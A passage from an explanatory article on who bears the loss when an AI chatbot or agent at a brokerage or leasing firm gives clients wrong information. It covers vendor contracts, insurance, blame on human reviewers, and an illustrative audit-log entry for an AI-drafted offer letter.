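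The contract matters most in dividing a loss between the firm and the vendor. Suppose a brokerage pays $2,000 a month for a chatbot, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, or $24,000. The chatbot gives six buyers the same wrong answer about parking, and each loses $15,000. If the vendor was entirely at fault, the brokerage recovers $24,000 of the $90,000 and bears the other $66,000. A higher cap would help only if the vendor had the money to pay.

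The contract should also record who wrote and who approved the agent's instructions. In a case like Harbor Group's, the vendor can blame the firm's policy and the firm can blame the vendor's settings. The firm should ask for notice before the vendor changes the model, access to conversation logs after the contract ends, and help defending claims.

None of these terms limits what the client can claim from the firm, because she did not agree to them. The firm can try to limit its liability in its own contract with her, but consumer law often prevents this. In the UK, for example, a firm cannot exclude its duty to use reasonable care and skill when providing services to consumers. An EU directive that applies from December 2026 makes it easier for people to claim directly against the makers of defective software. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial loss,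 so it would not help a buyer who was misled about parking.

### Whether professional insurance pays

Professional indemnity insurance, called errors and omissions insurance in the US, covers claims that a firm's careless work harmed a client. If the policy doesn't mention AI, it probably covers a chatbot's wrong answer in the same way as an employee's. But some insurers are adding exclusions for AI. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted one for several types of policy, including professional liability, that excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI. A firm should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers advice and messages that an AI agent produces without a person's approval.

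Separate insurance for AI failures is also available. In May 2025, Lloyd's of London launched policies through a startup called Armilla, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). They cover court claims by customers or others harmed by an underperforming AI product. The policies would not necessarily cover a regulator's fine, and an ordinary professional policy may exclude both fines and discrimination claims.

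How an insurance policy counts claims matters more for AI than for people, because software repeats its mistakes. Suppose a leasing chatbot misstates a fee to 60 tenants, who lose $3,000 each, and the firm must pay the first $5,000 of any claim. If the insurer treats these as 60 claims, none exceeds $5,000 and the firm pays all $180,000. If it treats them as one claim because they share a cause, the firm pays $5,000 and the insurer pays $175,000. Few firms have probably checked how their policy counts such claims.

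### The reviewer who takes the blame

Passi and Singh warn about the "moral crumple zone", a term from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the person closest to an automated system with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. That person takes the blame for failures they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

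One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room indicated that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, yet early accounts largely blamed the operators. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude lost control. Elish objects to accounts that stop at the operators' and pilots' mistakes and ignore the design that made those mistakes likely.

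The brokerage that doubled its AI agent's output without hiring more reviewers could easily blame a licensee for the agent's mistake. Short of time, she approves a message that promises a lower rent, and the brokerage tells the owner that a licensee approved it. That is true, but she didn't choose the volume or the software, and she had asked for more staff. The licensee could lose her licence if the owner complains to the regulator.

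Against this, one can argue that a named person has to be responsible. Otherwise, the brokerage can blame the vendor, the vendor can blame the settings, and the owner spends months finding out whom to complain to. If a licensee is named, the owner knows whom to contact first, and the regulator has a licence to suspend. A licensee whose career depends on the system is also more likely to refuse to launch it before it is ready.

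This is a good argument for naming somebody, but not for naming the reviewer. The owner's compensation comes from the brokerage or its insurer, not from the reviewer's salary. The threat of blame improves a system only if the person who would be blamed can change it. Experiments that simply told reviewers they were accountable had mixed results. The named person should therefore be whoever decides how many messages the AI agent sends, what it may do and how many people check it. In a small brokerage, that is usually the broker.

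Reviewers should still answer for what they control. A licensee who had ten minutes and the right documents, but approved a letter in nine seconds, has failed at her job. Before blaming her, the firm should check whether she could have read the source document, refused to send the letter and stopped the agent. If she could have done none of these, whoever designed the review is at fault.

### A record that settles the dispute

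The client will often have better evidence than the firm. Moffatt, for example, kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The law firm Spencer Fane warns landlords that anyone can question a leasing chatbot remotely and anonymously, and that every conversation leaves a written record that people can keep or share. A firm that uses a chatbot needs its own record of what happened before the message went out.

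The entry below is invented. It concerns an offer letter from which the AI agent left out the buyers' mortgage condition.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Client's instruction | Signed 7 August 2026: no more than $475,000; only with a mortgage condition; completion after 1 September |
| Model version | Vendor's release 4.2, installed 3 August; brokerage's instructions, version 17 |
| What the agent proposed | $468,000, completion on 14 September, no mortgage condition |
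| What the reviewer saw | The signed instructions beside the draft, with "No matching clause found" next to the mortgage condition |
| Reviewer and workload | Licensee D. Marsh; sixth letter of the day, two waiting |
| Time spent | Opened 10:42, decided 10:55 on 11 August; letter on screen for 11 minutes |
| Decision | Changed, then approved |
| Reason | "Mortgage condition missing. Added our standard clause, lender to decide within 21 days." |
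| What was sent | Full text of the final letter, sent 10:57 |

Suppose the buyers sign a contract on 20 August, the lender refuses the loan on 4 September, and the seller keeps the buyers' $10,000 deposit because the contract has no mortgage condition. The buyers blame the AI agent. The entry shows that the agent omitted the condition but the licensee restored it before the letter went out. Somebody must have dropped it in the nine days between the letter and the signing, so the brokerage and the buyers' lawyer know which drafts to compare.

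The software should fill in everything except the reason, and nobody should be able to edit an entry afterwards. If the licensee makes a mistake in her reason, she should correct it in a new entry. The firm should keep the record for as long as the client can sue, which in England is usually six years for a breach of contract.

A record can also count against the firm. If this entry showed that the letter was the 140th item of the day and was on screen for eight seconds, it would help the buyers' claim and help the licensee show that her workload was impossible. Keeping no record is not necessarily safer, because a tribunal can assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. Rivers did this in the Air Canada case when he accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 for the bereavement fare because the airline, which knew its own prices, offered no evidence of a different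 one.
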